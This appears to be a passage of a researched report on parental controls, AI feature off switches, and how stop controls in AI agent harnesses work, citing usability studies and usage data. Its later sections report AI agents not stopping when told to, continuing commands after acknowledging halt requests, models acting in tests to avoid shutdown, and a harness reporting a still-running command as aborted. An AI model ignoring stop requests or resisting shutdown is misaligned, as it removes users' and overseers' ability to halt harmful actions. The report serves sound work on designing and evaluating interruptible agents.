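In the 2026 survey, 81 to 86 percent of parents and children who had controls said that they worked, depending on the type. If that holds for phones, about two in five families with a smartphone have a control that they think works. These figures leave out families who gave up on a control, and nobody tested the controls. TikTok and Disney helped pay for the research, which is a reason to be more careful with the favorable figures than with the low rates of use.

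### What account records show

Parents may overstate their use of controls in surveys because they want to seem careful. Company records avoid this problem, but companies seldom publish them. Two figures came out in August 2026, when a group of US states took Meta to trial, claiming it had designed Instagram and Facebook to be addictive to children.

Teenagers could switch on Take a Break, which reminds them to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night. According to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, a report from the news agency AFP, internal documents put adoption at 1.8 percent for Take a Break and 8.7 percent for Quiet Mode. Stanciuc (2026), in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less*, also gives the 1.8 percent as a share of teenagers.

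In December 2021, the day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified to Congress, Meta said in a blog post that more than 90 percent of teens who set the reminders kept them on. Both numbers can be true, because Meta's covers only teens who had already found the feature and wanted it. If 1.8 percent of teenagers turn a reminder on and 90 percent of those keep it, about 1.6 percent of all teenagers have it.

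Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption, and said use had since improved significantly. He had hoped for more and wished Meta had fixed the feature sooner, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026).

Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm And More* reports that the number of supervised American teenagers more than doubled from the previous year, but it gives no starting figure. The share of teenagers supervised could have risen from 1 to 2.1 percent or from 30 to 63 percent. In court, Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the percentage of teen accounts with parental controls turned on.

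Regulators have also had trouble getting reliable figures. Ofcom's *Protecting children* records that the British regulator fined TikTok £1.875 million in July 2024 for failing to respond accurately to a formal request for information about its parental controls.

### Why parents leave the controls alone

In 2025 the research firm Ipsos held 15 focus groups and ten interviews for Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, with parents of children aged 7 to 17. DSIT's *Parental Media Literacy* (2025) focuses on parents with little confidence in their digital skills. Whether they used controls depended on knowing what was available, feeling able to set it up, the child's age, and how much independence they thought the child should have. Some acted when the child got a first device, and others after something bad had happened online, too late for an off setting to prevent it.

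Setting up the controls takes work. One parent of a nine-year-old told Herbert and colleagues that restricting programs with Apple's controls was "a long and laborious process". FOSI suspects that difficulty and lack of time keep use low. Its founder, Stephen Balkam, told Fortune (2025) that many parents in an earlier survey admitted asking their children to help with the set-up, which he said "upends the whole notion of what parental controls means". A child who helped choose the settings knows what they cover and what they leave out.

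Many parents also don't think they need more help. According to Ofcom's *Children and Parents* (2025), 77 percent of British parents whose children go online believe they know enough to keep them safe. But in FOSI's 2026 survey, 27 percent of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38 percent of children said they had. If the parents and children came from similar families and answered accurately, at least 29 percent of the children who used AI had parents who did not know about it ((38 − 27) ÷ 38 ≈ 0.29).

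Some parents reasonably choose to rely on something other than parental controls. In the Australian survey, 62 percent of parents of three- and four-year-olds used a control, compared with 82 percent of parents of children aged five to ten. Herbert and colleagues explain that parents of the youngest children rely more on watching them directly. Parents of teenagers in the British focus groups put more emphasis on talking to their children. Nine in ten children in FOSI's 2026 survey felt able to tell their parents if something online made them feel unsafe.

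A household rule has the same weakness as an in-band stop, since it works only if the child obeys it. But a rule covers every device, including a console that nobody has configured. It is hard to tell from surveys whether controls work better than rules. FOSI found in 2025 that parents who reported less screen time were more likely to have installed controls. The controls may have reduced screen time, or strict parents may be more likely both to install controls and to limit screen time in other ways.

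### What a parent can switch off in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), either the parent or the teenager can send an invitation, but the other must accept it before the parent can change the teenager's settings. Consumer Reports notes that the parent also needs a ChatGPT account. A family therefore gets these controls only if someone knows they exist and both parent and teenager agree to use them.

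The list of settings has grown since then. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* gives the current list.

| Setting | What it does | At first |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds safeguards against, for example, graphic content and sexual roleplay | On |
| Improve the model | Lets OpenAI use the teenager's chats to improve its models | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about the teenager | On where available |
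| Health | Lets the teenager connect health data | On where available |
| Voice, image generation | Two separate switches for these features | On |
| Codex network access | Lets code run by ChatGPT Work connect to online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT Work visit public websites | On |
| Study mode, study hours | Start new chats in study mode, always or at set times | Off |
| Quiet hours | Block ChatGPT completely at set times | Off |

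"On" means more protection in the first row and more exposure in most of the others. A hurried parent who turned everything off would remove the safeguard against sensitive content along with the features that worried them. Quiet hours are the only setting that blocks ChatGPT entirely, and they do nothing until the parent picks the times. The teenager can still use ChatGPT during study hours, despite the similar name.

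Two of the switches limit what ChatGPT can do as an agent. They withhold a permission in advance, rather than requiring the user to approve each step during a task. Each covers only one route to the internet. Turning off network access for code, for example, doesn't affect the cloud browser, search, plugins or apps, so a parent who wants to keep the agent offline has to know about all of these routes.

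OpenAI warns that when a parent changes a setting, the change may apply only to new conversations, so it may not affect the conversation that prompted it. The parent can't check, because linking the accounts doesn't show them the teenager's chats or current activity. The closest thing to an emergency stop is a block of quiet hours that starts immediately, which the parent would have to create in the settings.

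A parent can ask ChatGPT to change some of the other settings, but the change takes effect only after the parent reviews it and presses "Allow". This is a sensible safeguard against misunderstandings. OpenAI does not let parents change quiet hours this way.

The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then notifies the parent, who loses the settings and the safety alerts. Only one parent or guardian can link to each teenager, so if the parents are separated, one of them has no controls. The link also ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as an adult. If it does so too soon, the parent can't restore the controls alone, because the teenager has to accept a new invitation.

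OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that people can get round its safeguards if they try. The controls therefore best suit a teenager who more or less agrees with them, which limits how far OpenAI could tighten them. If parents could read every chat, more teenagers would presumably refuse the invitation or unlink, and lose the content safeguards that linking adds.

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) describes existing controls as mainly coarse ones that determine whether, when and where a child can use AI. It argues that controls might work better if they applied to individual conversations, because a chatbot's answers vary and so might a parent's view of them. A parent who is happy for a child to ask about diets for a biology project may feel differently about the same question late at night.

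The paper also says that a child who has access gets the same chatbot as everyone else. That is no longer entirely true of ChatGPT, which adds safeguards to linked accounts. Meta's Family Center pages list supervision for the Meta AI chatbot as well as for Instagram and Facebook.

### When ChatGPT alerts a parent

Parents can't see the chats, so they depend on OpenAI's alerts to notice trouble. At launch, the alerts covered signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm. Software flagged conversations, and trained staff reviewed them before anyone contacted the parent. OpenAI said that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, and that it preferred this to staying silent. It intended to set a low threshold for alerts because a missed case could end in a death.

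OpenAI has since added alerts for behaviour that suggests an eating disorder and for accounts that it closes permanently over violence. It is gradually adding alerts for conversations it ends and accounts it suspends for the same reason. It says that the alerts are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns. Some also depend on how the teenager uses ChatGPT. For example, voice conversations and activity in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can't trigger the newest alerts about violence.

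*Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) describes a test of the parental alerts from before these additions. Conversations about physical harm triggered alerts sporadically, those about pornography and health advice did so less often, and some other subjects triggered none. In some cases, the chat showed the child a warning or a toned-down answer. OpenAI's system had evidently treated these exchanges as a problem, but it did not alert the parent, who could have changed the settings.

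More kinds of danger probably lead to an alert now than the test's results suggest. But sexual content is still not on OpenAI's list of triggers, so parents may never get an email about it. The paper warns that families who rely on the emails may feel safer than they are. It proposes giving parents a summary, on by default, of what ChatGPT has blocked, so that they can adjust the controls. If the summary left out the wording of the chats, it could still help parents do this without giving teenagers much more reason to unlink their accounts.

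### One switch for a browser's AI features

Adults also use off settings for themselves, to keep AI features out of programs they already have. Firefox 148, which Mozilla began to release on 24 February 2026, has an "AI controls" section in its desktop settings. The "Block AI enhancements" switch there blocks all of the browser's generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. In *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026), Mozilla promises that updates won't undo this choice and that users who make it won't see pop-ups about new AI features.

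Users can also set each feature separately. The five features at launch were translation, image descriptions in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a sidebar chatbot. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* explains the three settings. "Available" means that the user can see and use a feature, "Enabled" that they have chosen to use it, and "Blocked" that it is hidden and unusable.

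Separate switches alone would be a poor way to turn everything off. Suppose a user has a 90 percent chance of finding and correctly setting each one, independently of the others. They would turn off all five features only 59 percent of the time. If Mozilla added five more, they would turn off all ten only 35 percent of the time. With a single switch, the chance would stay at 90 percent however many features were added. The user also wouldn't have to read about each update to check for new features to block.

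The switch covers less than its name suggests. Mozilla excludes older machine learning that browsers have used for years, such as software that ranks or classifies things. A setting for Firefox's own features also can't be expected to remove AI from websites. In December 2025, a former Mozilla employee writing on hidde.blog complained about Google's default AI summaries in search results, Microsoft's Copilot in nearly all its products, and an AI button in WhatsApp that, by this account, users can't turn off. Someone who wants to avoid all of these has to look for a separate control in each product.

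He welcomed the "AI kill switch" that Mozilla had announced for Firefox, but he wanted AI features to be off until users asked for them. He also asked Mozilla never to reverse a user's refusal. The promise that settings will survive updates meets the second request but not the first, since the user still has to turn the blocking on.

Hiding a feature is also different from removing it. He already used a version of Firefox that other developers maintain without the AI features, and thought the switch would help them keep up with Mozilla's changes. Hiding is enough for a user who is tired of pop-ups, but someone who distrusts the software may want the code removed, for the same reason that people prefer a microphone that is physically disconnected to one that is only muted in software. A missing menu item doesn't show whether the feature's files are still on the computer.

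The comparison with a microphone overstates the risk, because many of Firefox's AI features use models that run on the user's own computer. A dormant one is much less threatening than a microphone that might be sending sound to a company. Hiding features also lets users change their minds later, for example by making translation available when they need it and keeping everything else blocked. This would be slower if Firefox had to download and install the missing parts first.

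A personal off setting cannot address some of his objections, such as his worries about students who stop reading long texts and about the electricity that AI consumes. Turning the features off for himself would not protect him from the effects of other people's use, but a default setting might change how many people use them.

### Choosing the default

In September 2024, Meta began automatically placing teenagers on Instagram in Teen Accounts, which turn on the app's time-limiting tools by default. *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (Fairplay, 2025), drawing on Meta's own statements, describes the accounts as private, with the strictest messaging settings. After 60 minutes of use in a day, teenagers get a notification telling them to leave the app, but they can ignore it and keep scrolling. A "sleep mode" mutes notifications between 10 pm and 7 am.

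Meta could have turned on Quiet Mode by default for younger teenagers earlier, but its leaders did not approve the change, according to testimony by George Volichenko, a data scientist who had worked on safety at Instagram. He said that the setting was hard to find, which kept adoption down, and that making it the default would have had a "notable negative impact" on how much people used the app. Meta earns more when people stay longer, so it has a financial reason to keep this kind of off setting optional.

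We can compare an optional setting with a default by counting the people each one gets wrong. Let *w* be the share of people who would be better off with the setting, and *k* the share of those who would turn it on themselves. Let *u* be the share of everyone else who would turn it off if it came switched on. If protection is worth B to a person who needs it and an unwanted setting costs C to a person who doesn't, the default is better when

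w(1 − k)B > (1 − w)(1 − u)C

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 30 would benefit from a setting. If one in ten of them would find it, offering it as an option protects 3 people, and turning it on by default protects 27 more. If half of the other 70 would turn it off, 35 people keep a setting they don't want. The default is then worthwhile if protecting one person matters at least 1.3 times as much as annoying one. That threshold rises to 2.6 if nobody can turn the setting off, and falls to about 0.26 if nine in ten of the 70 turn it off.

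Making a default easy to turn off therefore makes it much more acceptable. But the formula applies only if everyone who needs the setting keeps it on, which is doubtful when the setting is meant to stop a teenager from scrolling at night. If half of the 30 people who need it also turned it off, the default would still protect 15 people instead of 3, but a lock would protect all 30.

Teenagers under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen any of Instagram's built-in protections, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*. For the "13+" setting, which filters what teenagers see, Meta adds that a parent can give permission only after turning on supervision. Parents now get the strict settings by default and have to learn how the controls work if they want looser ones.

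Meta says that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in the 13+ setting and, according to PPC Land (2026), cites this as a sign of acceptance. This is weak evidence of acceptance because a teenager who wants to leave has to persuade a parent, who may first have to set up supervision. Many of those who stayed may have wanted to leave. But the figure does show how many people a default reaches. Even if half of those teenagers stayed only because leaving was difficult, the other 45 percent would still be 25 times the share who turned on Take a Break when it was optional.

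A default can also help a family that could not have set it up. One parent in the British focus groups relied on the filter that came with the home internet connection and had "no idea how to turn that on or off". The filter still works for the child, but if it blocks a page the child needs for homework, the parent won't know how to unblock it.

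## What happens when a user tells an AI agent to stop

If the off settings didn't prevent a problem, the user has to stop the AI agent mid-task. How well that works depends on what the agent is doing at the time.

An AI model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which developers call a harness, turns the text into actions. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the task and the conversation so far. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a web page. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, until the work is done. A stop can take hold at four points in this loop:

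1. While the model is writing its reply, the harness can discard the reply. Usually nothing has happened yet, though some harnesses start reading files before the reply is complete.
2. When the reply has arrived, the harness can decline to start the tools it asks for.
3. While a tool is running, the harness has to end a separate program, or get another company's server to give up.
4. When the tool has finished, the harness can end the loop instead of sending the model another request.

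A harness that checks for a stop only once per cycle can let one more tool start, so Joshi recommends checking before every tool and every request to the model. The harness also has to withdraw any permission requests still on the screen. Otherwise a user who has pressed stop may click "Allow" on an old request and start the step she meant to prevent. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a harness that records each tool it didn't start as cancelled, because gaps in the record can cause errors later.

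An agent is hardest to stop while it is running a tool. Joshi tested this on their own harness, in a mode that runs a single task from the command line. In all three attempts, pressing the stop keys during a 30-second command immediately produced the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished its work. The program then exited with the code that normally means success. Three attempts on one product can't show how common the fault is, but they show that a stop message can be false even when the model has done nothing wrong.

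### Why a typed "stop" may not work

Many agents accept new messages while they work. *Interactive mode*, part of Anthropic's manual for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that such a message doesn't interrupt the agent. If tools are running, the message waits until they finish. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes the same limit for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

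A typed "stop" can be useless if the agent reads it only after finishing its current command. Suppose the email agent from the earlier example deletes all 1,000 emails in an inbox with one command, at two a second. The command takes 500 seconds, and the agent doesn't read "stop" until the inbox is empty. A control that ended the command after 29 seconds would save 942 emails.

A model that reads the message still has to interpret it. In June 2026, GitHub told users of its Copilot command-line agent that anything they typed while the agent was thinking counted as steering, which the agent considers in the context of the current task. This works well for a correction such as "use the other folder". But "stop" becomes one more instruction alongside the original task, and the model might take it to mean "stop after this file".

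*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether AI agents stop when told to. While the agents were checking a server's disk space, memory and so on, a notice told them to issue no further commands. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, never stopped in 40 trials. In half of the trials, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and neither model ever mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation. The models acknowledged it every time but still ran about 2.5 more commands on average. They tended to finish the job before mentioning the request.

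Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 trials when the notice appeared in a command's output. All three models are now old. The server check was also harmless, so a model had little reason to treat the halt as urgent. A formal notice also differs from a user typing "stop" in her own words. Newer models may well obey more often, but a user can't tell from the chat box whether hers will.

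Munirathinam then compared asking models to stop with forcing them to. On a simulated task, six models stopped when asked in 28 of 120 trials. Gemini accounted for 20 of these, so the other five stopped in only 8 of 100. When the harness checked for the halt notice and ended the loop, all 120 runs stopped. As Munirathinam says, that result was certain in advance, because stopping no longer depended on the model. But the harness looks for the notice in the results that tools return, so it would not interrupt a tool that was still running.

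Some models have also acted in tests to avoid being shut down, so a stop should not rest on the model's cooperation.

An out-of-band stop doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but the builder still has to put it where the agent can't interfere with it. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) describes a program that checks an outside setting before every action. The demonstration uses an environment variable, which is a poor choice because a program gets its own copy when it starts. Changing the original later wouldn't stop a running agent, and the agent could change its own copy. A shared database, which Hemingway suggests for real use, avoids both problems if the agent isn't allowed to write to it.

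### The same key does different things

A user who knows not to rely on the chat box can still press the wrong key, because the key differs between agents. Esc interrupts Claude Code, but in Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, it never stops the work and only shows a hint to press Ctrl+C, according to xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*. If there is text in the box, the first Ctrl+C only clears it, so a user who has half typed "stop" has to press Ctrl+C twice.

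Stopping Copilot with Esc takes two presses within half a second. GitHub describes Ctrl+C as the quicker way, but if the user has lined up further requests, each press removes one of them, and the agent can't be stopped until they are all gone. Someone with three requests waiting has to press four times. A few months earlier, GitHub had described a single press that stopped everything, so people who learned the old behaviour may now think that the key is broken. The factory operators with two differently arranged robot pendants had a similar problem, although no update had changed the layouts.

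Queued messages can also cause a stop command to start new work. When a user interrupts Claude Code with Esc, it immediately sends any messages she has queued. Kiro, another coding agent, does the same with a queued correction. This is convenient if the message says "write the other tests instead". But if she is trying to stop a damaging action and had earlier queued "then do the same to the archive folder", pressing the stop key would make the agent start damaging that folder too. It would be safer to halt the current action on the first press and hold everything else until the user decides what to do with it.

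### What can survive a stop

A stop button that ends only the main loop can leave other things running. The table lists what a stop should do about each one and what the user should read on the screen.

| What may remain | What the stop should do | What the screen should say |
|---|---|---|
| A command on the user's computer | End it, along with any programs it started | "Stopped. The agent had already moved 40 of 200 files." |
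| A request already sent to another service | Try to cancel it, then check the outcome | "The payment may have gone through. Check with your bank before trying again." |
| Helper agents | Stop them all | "Stopped the agent and its three helpers." |
| Scheduled tasks and queued messages | Hold them until the user decides | "On hold: one task due at 7 am tomorrow." |
| Access tokens | Offer to revoke them | "This agent can still sign in to your email. Remove its access?" |
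| A copy in the cloud | Tell the server to stop, and wait for an answer | "Still running on our servers. Trying again." |

A short delay before stopping a command is sometimes better than stopping it instantly. Copilot completes a file write already in progress, because a half-written file may be worse than either the old version or the new one. The delay is fine if the screen shows "stopping" until the write is finished, and only then "stopped".

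Claude Code may also move a long command to the background instead of ending it. It normally does this when a command reaches its time limit. It also does this when the user presses "send now", a key for messages that can't wait, if the running command can be moved. The command then continues while the model reads the message. A user who typed "stop" and pressed "send now" could get a prompt reply from the agent while the command was still deleting files.

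If the stop interrupts a request to another service, the harness may be unable to determine whether the request went through. Closing the connection to a bank doesn't recall a transfer. Joshi's harness has the same problem after a crash, and marks an interrupted action as "outcome unknown, check before repeating". That would be good advice for users too, since repeating a payment that did go through means paying twice.

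A helper agent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of the job. It runs its own loop, so ending the main agent's loop doesn't necessarily end the helper's. Joshi wants helpers to stop when the agent that started them stops, and to record who stopped them, but warns that a command the helper started early can keep running.

Scheduled tasks are easy to forget because they aren't running when the user presses stop. An agent that she stops on Monday afternoon may start again on Tuesday morning with the same faulty instructions. Restarting the program can also resume work she had stopped. Joshi describes a fault in which a crash-recovery marker remains after a deliberate stop, so the harness picks the work up again.

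Access tokens stay valid after the agent's process ends, and another copy of the agent could use them. Revoking them automatically would stop the agent most thoroughly, but it could break other programs that share the same token. If users learned that pressing stop meant an hour of signing in again, they would be less willing to press it. Offering to revoke access after the agent has stopped avoids this.

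Shutting a laptop doesn't stop an agent that runs in the cloud; it only cuts the user off from the controls. Closing a window may not stop a local agent either. Anthropic says a session started from Claude Code's list of agents keeps running after the user closes the list.

Even when a cloud agent has a stop control, it may be hard to find. GitLab's *Ability to cancel a flow session*, a request to improve its software-development service, explains that users could stop a remote agent only by shutting down the whole pipeline, the chain of automated jobs it ran in. The request calls this "counter-intuitive" and adds that the resulting errors can look like an ordinary failure.

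### Stopping and undoing

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context from the changes the agent has made in the world, which remain after a stop. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the changes. If an agent has told a customer that her order is cancelled, deleting that step from the context does not remove the message she received.

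A second action can sometimes make up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a message that cancels a mistaken notification. Other actions, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement, have no such remedy. The paper proposes an undo window that clearly marks the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't assume "undo" will reverse everything. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit permission before an agent does anything it can't compensate for, such as sending an email.

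Irreversible actions make up a large share of what agents can do. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) rated 536 tools that agents can use. The draft ratings put 333 tools in the lowest class, for tools that only read, and 115 in the highest, for irreversible actions. So more than half of the 203 tools that can change something could make irreversible changes. The ratings are rough. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher. The ratings also cover the tools available to agents, not how often agents use them.

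Undoing an agent's work can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased what someone else had written in it since. GitHub's guide to undoing Copilot's work contradicts itself. The main text says that restoring files leaves the user's own later edits in place, but a warning box says that it reverts everything, including manual edits. If the warning is right, a user who trusts the main text could lose her own work.

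Copilot's undo is also weakest after large accidents. It doesn't restore files over 10 MB, and it doesn't restore any files if the agent changes more than 500 in response to one request. Users need a separate backup to recover those files.

Researchers have paid little attention to undoing what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback. Even fewer dealt with effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions.

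### Slack's stop button

Slack, a workplace chat service, gives its users access to agents that other companies build and run. Slack's *The next wave of Agent messaging experience* (August 2026) announced a built-in stop button for these agents. Each agent's builder controls whether the button appears and what it does.

According to Slack's developer guide *Agent sessions*, Slack shows the user a "Working..." sign when an app reports that its agent is working. Slack adds a stop button only if the app has subscribed to the stop event, a message that Slack sends when somebody clicks the button. Otherwise, Slack "has no way to deliver the stop request", and the user sees a loading indicator that she can't click. Slack sends a warning about the missing subscription to the app, where only the developer is likely to see it.

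If the app has subscribed to the event, it should respond to a click by ending the work, cleaning up, confirming to the user that it has stopped, and changing its status in Slack. The event doesn't have to pass through the AI model, so a well-built app can act on it reliably, but Slack can't make the app do so.

An agent may appear to have stopped when it hasn't. Slack's *agent_session_stopped event* shows that Slack itself halts any message the agent is streaming into the chat. An app that ignored the event would appear to stop, because its message would break off mid-sentence, but it could still be changing records in a customer database.

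The status doesn't prove that the agent has stopped either. It doesn't change when the user clicks stop, because the app has to update it. If the app does nothing, the "working" status expires after an hour, and Slack then marks the session as "active", the status for an agent that is ready for its next request. The agent would appear idle even if it had never stopped.

Slack can't end a program on another company's server, but it controls the app's access to Slack. It could in principle suspend that access on every click, which would work without the app's cooperation but only inside Slack. A company that hosts agents can end their sessions directly. Microsoft's *Stop a session* describes a command that does this on Microsoft's own platform. The two kinds of button could look identical to a user.

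### An audit of 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) looked for documented stop controls in 30 widely used agents and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could run on their own but had no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n.

On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the one in question from use. This makes an unnecessary stop much more disruptive. An employee who suspects that one agent is sending wrong invoices may hesitate to stop it if that also halts the agents that answer customers.

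The audit relied on public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues tried some of the products' interfaces but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved, so an agent without a documented stop may still have one. The company may describe it only to paying customers, only in a language other than English or Mandarin, or not at all, because it thought the button too obvious to mention. The index therefore distinguishes "None found" from a confirmed "None". Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

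Two of the four, MobileAgent and n8n, publish the code of their agent frameworks. Someone who runs such an agent on her own computer can end its process, whether or not the manual mentions it, if she knows how, but that is little help to an ordinary user. The audit describes the market at the end of 2025, so any of the four may have documented a control since.

The same limits apply to the 20 agents with a documented control, because nobody tested whether using it ended running commands, helpers and scheduled tasks. The audit is good evidence about what a buyer could learn from the documents, but weak evidence about which agents actually stop.

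### Proposals for regulating the controls

Feng and colleagues, who examined 22 agent systems, want regulators to require interfaces that let users interrupt an agent at any point. They also want a takeover control, which lets the user do part of the task herself. If an agent is filling in a tax form wrongly, she could correct the form and hand it back to the agent instead of abandoning it.

Existing takeover controls vary in how easy they are to find. ChatGPT's agent has one in a menu, while in Orca, an experimental browser, the user hovers over the agent's cursor. Handing the task back is also difficult, because the agent has to notice what the user changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* found that even capable web agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions after a user revises a request. An agent might put the wrong figure back into the tax form.

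Rollback is the least developed of the proposals. Feng and colleagues say that an interface needs a safe way to deal with actions the agent has recently completed, but they treat the design as an open problem. An undo button can't reverse every email or payment, so it would be more realistic for a law to require the agent to list what it has done, and which of those actions it can reverse, than to require only the button.

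Developers already have a reason to offer stop and takeover controls, because they make a product easier to use. Feng and colleagues would still regulate these controls, because a company might remove them for convenience, under market pressure or after an experiment on its users. They also advise regulators to start with the features that developers have the least incentive to build. By that standard, requiring a stop button to end helpers and background commands is more urgent than requiring a visible button. Customers notice when the button is missing, but they are much less likely to notice whether it ends those other processes.

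Feng and colleagues want independent evaluators to check that such controls behave as expected. Evaluators would have to look at more than what the agent displays. Joshi's harness reported a command as aborted while the command was still running, so it would have passed a test that checked only its messages.

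## How people supervise and interrupt AI agents: usability tests and usage records

A stop control helps a user only if they notice that the agent is in trouble. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people use AI agents for the first time. Each person thought aloud while spending 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a talk. They used Manus and OpenAI's Operator, both of which can browse the web and operate a computer.

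Most people completed their tasks and liked the agents, but Shome and colleagues identified five barriers:

1. People did not know what the agents could do or why they did it, so writing a prompt felt like a gamble.
2. The agents asked for trust before showing that they deserved it. One participant did not want to hand over Google account details.
3. The agents worked in much the same way for everyone, although some people wanted a say in every slide and others only wanted the finished set.
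4. Communicating with the agents took too much effort. People struggled to put all their preferences into words, and then faced pages of output.
5. The agents did not recognise their own limits. Operator kept trying to use slide-making websites that it couldn't control.

Fourteen of the 31 people ran into at least one malfunction, and many did not realise it. Operator usually froze without showing an error message. People blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves, and kept rewording their prompts until the interviewer stepped in.

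Manus listed every action it took, but the list went by too quickly for people to pick out the important steps. One participant couldn't tell whether "clicking element" was a normal step or a sign of a fault.

Operator and Manus both had a "Take Over" button that gave the user control of the agent's computer, but one participant still asked for a pause button in case the agent went "off the rails", and another wanted a stop button to limit how long it worked on each prompt. When Operator asked people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. People who understand the label that way are unlikely to press the button to stop the agent. Manus also accepted new messages while it worked, but some people didn't notice this or feared that a message would make it lose its progress.

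The tasks were easy and mistakes did no real damage, so the study is better evidence of what confuses people than of how quickly they would stop a harmful action. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT's agent, and newer models probably get stuck less often. But the experiments on visual search suggest that people may be worse at noticing faults when they are rare.

### When people step in

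In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded when people took control from a web-browsing agent. Twenty people each did 20 tasks with the agent, which they could pause or take over. The ten tasks that the researchers set took an average of 8.7 steps each, of which people carried out 1.6 themselves. The ten that people chose took an average of 7 steps, of which they carried out 0.9.

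Users stepped in to correct mistakes, break loops, add a preference they had left out, and get past obstacles such as captchas. Some also stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo, especially in tasks they had already had to repeat.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups. One group stepped in often and shared the work with the agent, one stepped in briefly and always handed control back, and one stepped in late and then usually finished the task themselves. The fourth hardly ever stepped in. The study had twenty participants, too few to show how common each habit is.

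A recent failure can make people more alert, but the effect may fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task. When a successful task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers accounted for task difficulty.

### Interruptions in Claude Code

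Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting on a message and stopping.

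Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57 percent similarly said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

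The same figures could arise even if users were not watching more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval unless the user changed the settings, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users learning they could turn the prompts off.

The new and experienced users are also partly different people. The data, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day. People who gave up after a week count only as new users. If heavy users interrupted more from the start, the average interruption rate would rise with experience even if nobody changed their habits.

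The increase is small in absolute terms. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session has about four turns, so interruptions rose from roughly one every five sessions to one every three. The averages also don't show that people interrupted more in the sessions they auto-approved. The extra interruptions could have come from sessions that involved some approvals, which may still be more than half of experienced users' sessions.

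Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than a fault. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. Most often, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), or found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In at least 19 percent of cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the task.

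Users don't always interrupt more as they gain experience. Between August and December, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in about 4.5 percent of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, and the rate was stable over the months of the study. This confirms that interruptions are uncommon, but it doesn't test whether individuals interrupt more as they gain experience.

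Users objected after the agent had finished on about 46 percent of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Half of all turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, which often leaves too little time to notice a problem and interrupt. Objecting afterwards usually works for code, which the developer can discard, but not for an email that the agent has already sent.

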